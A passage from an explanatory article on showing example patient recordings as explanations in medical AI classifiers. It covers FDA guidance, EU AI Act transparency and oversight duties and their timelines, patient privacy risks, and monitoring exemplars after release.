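The fourth criterion in the FDA's guidance comes closest to requiring exemplars. The FDA suggests helping professionals understand a recommendation by showing how the logic applied to the patient, for instance through comparison with a reference database. In its example, software for people with chronic lung disease compares a patient's daily steps with those of similar people in its database. But the guidance isn't binding, comparison is only one acceptable method, and the criterion is for software that is exempt from device regulation, which ECG and EEG classifiers can't be.

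It is still a useful checklist. Another of the agency's examples is a program trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. It fails the fourth criterion partly because professionals can't tell whether the developers kept the training and test data separate, or which variables influenced the result. A display of exemplars could easily leave the influential variables unclear too.

The FDA's transparency principles for devices recommend explaining how a model reached its output when that information is available and easy to understand, but they do not specify the form of the explanation.

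### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act sets transparency requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices. Deployers, the organisations that use a system, must be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, limitations, foreseeable risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The European Commission's *Article 13* page gives the current text.

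Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The system's design must also help them stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it.

Exemplars could help with interpretation, but neither article requires them. They could work against Article 14 if they make people more likely to accept wrong predictions. A developer who cites them as evidence of compliance should therefore have trial results to support the claim.

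These duties haven't taken effect yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and to 2 December 2027 for a separate list of high-risk uses. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* includes law enforcement among those uses, so the 2027 date would probably apply to a forensic audio tool made for the police. Factory systems that count as safety components of machinery will instead come under the machinery rules, which are due to include equivalent requirements by August 2028.

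A system already on the market when the duties start will be subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council made an exception for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is unclear whether replacing a few exemplars would count as a significant design change.

The duties may never apply directly to medical devices. A proposal dated 16 December 2025 would simplify the rules for devices (European Parliament, 2025). According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, it would also remove devices from the direct scope of the high-risk requirements unless a further EU act applied them. Parliament was due to vote on the simplification in December 2026 (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*,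 2026).

### One patient's recording on another patient's screen

Bektaş and Gönen prefer prototypes that correspond to real patients because the software can then display an actual medical record. But the software will then also show those patients' data to clinicians who never treated them, possibly at every hospital that installs it.

Removing the name may not make a recording anonymous. ProtoSSL's training relied on features that persist across a patient's ECGs, so someone with another ECG from the same patient might be able to link the two. Showing a rare diagnosis with the patient's age and hospital further reduces the number of people it could be, and a friend could quickly recognise a voice.

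The AI Act doesn't remove this problem, because EU data protection law still applies to personal data in AI systems. The European Parliament and Council widened the permission to use sensitive data for detecting and correcting bias, but anyone relying on it must not give other parties access to the data and must delete the data once the bias is corrected. The permission can therefore hardly justify displaying exemplars permanently.

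Developers have several options, and each has a cost.

| Option | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use only recordings whose patients agreed to this display | Real exemplars with a clear basis for showing them | Fewer to choose from, especially for rare conditions |
| Show only the matched stretch, without age, date or hospital | Less information to identify the patient | Less context for judging the match |
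| Let each hospital use its own patients as exemplars | Recordings stay within the hospital | Every site has a different classifier to review and test |
| Generate artificial exemplars | No patient's actual recording appears | No original record to check, and the result may still closely resemble a training patient |

For most medical systems, it seems most practical to give reviewers the full record under stricter access rules and show ordinary users only what they need to judge the match. Disguising a voice is riskier than trimming an ECG, because changing the pitch could also change the feature that produced the match.

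If a patient later withdraws their agreement, the developers should follow the full procedure for replacing an exemplar, not just delete the picture. A classifier that searches all its training recordings would also have to drop the patient's recordings from the search.

### After release

The hospital should log each prediction with the exemplar shown, the similarity score, the machine and the user's decision. If users normally reject 15% of matches, an exemplar they reject 8 times out of 20 should be reviewed again. Chance alone would produce 8 or more rejections about 0.6% of the time, so checking 45 exemplars would raise a false alarm roughly once every four rounds.

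The more dangerous exemplars are those that lead people to accept errors. Reviewers can't find these from rejections, so they have to compare accepted predictions with later evidence, such as a scan, a blood test or a repair report. If an exemplar appears beside 5% of all predictions but 30% of the accepted errors, it needs investigating even if users like it.

Hospitals can use similarity scores to detect possible problems before any diagnosis turns out to be wrong. For example, if the average score from one ECG machine drops the week after a software update, the hospital can investigate.

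In the EU, high-risk systems will need a formal monitoring plan, and the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The plan should name someone at each site with the authority to switch off the classifier.
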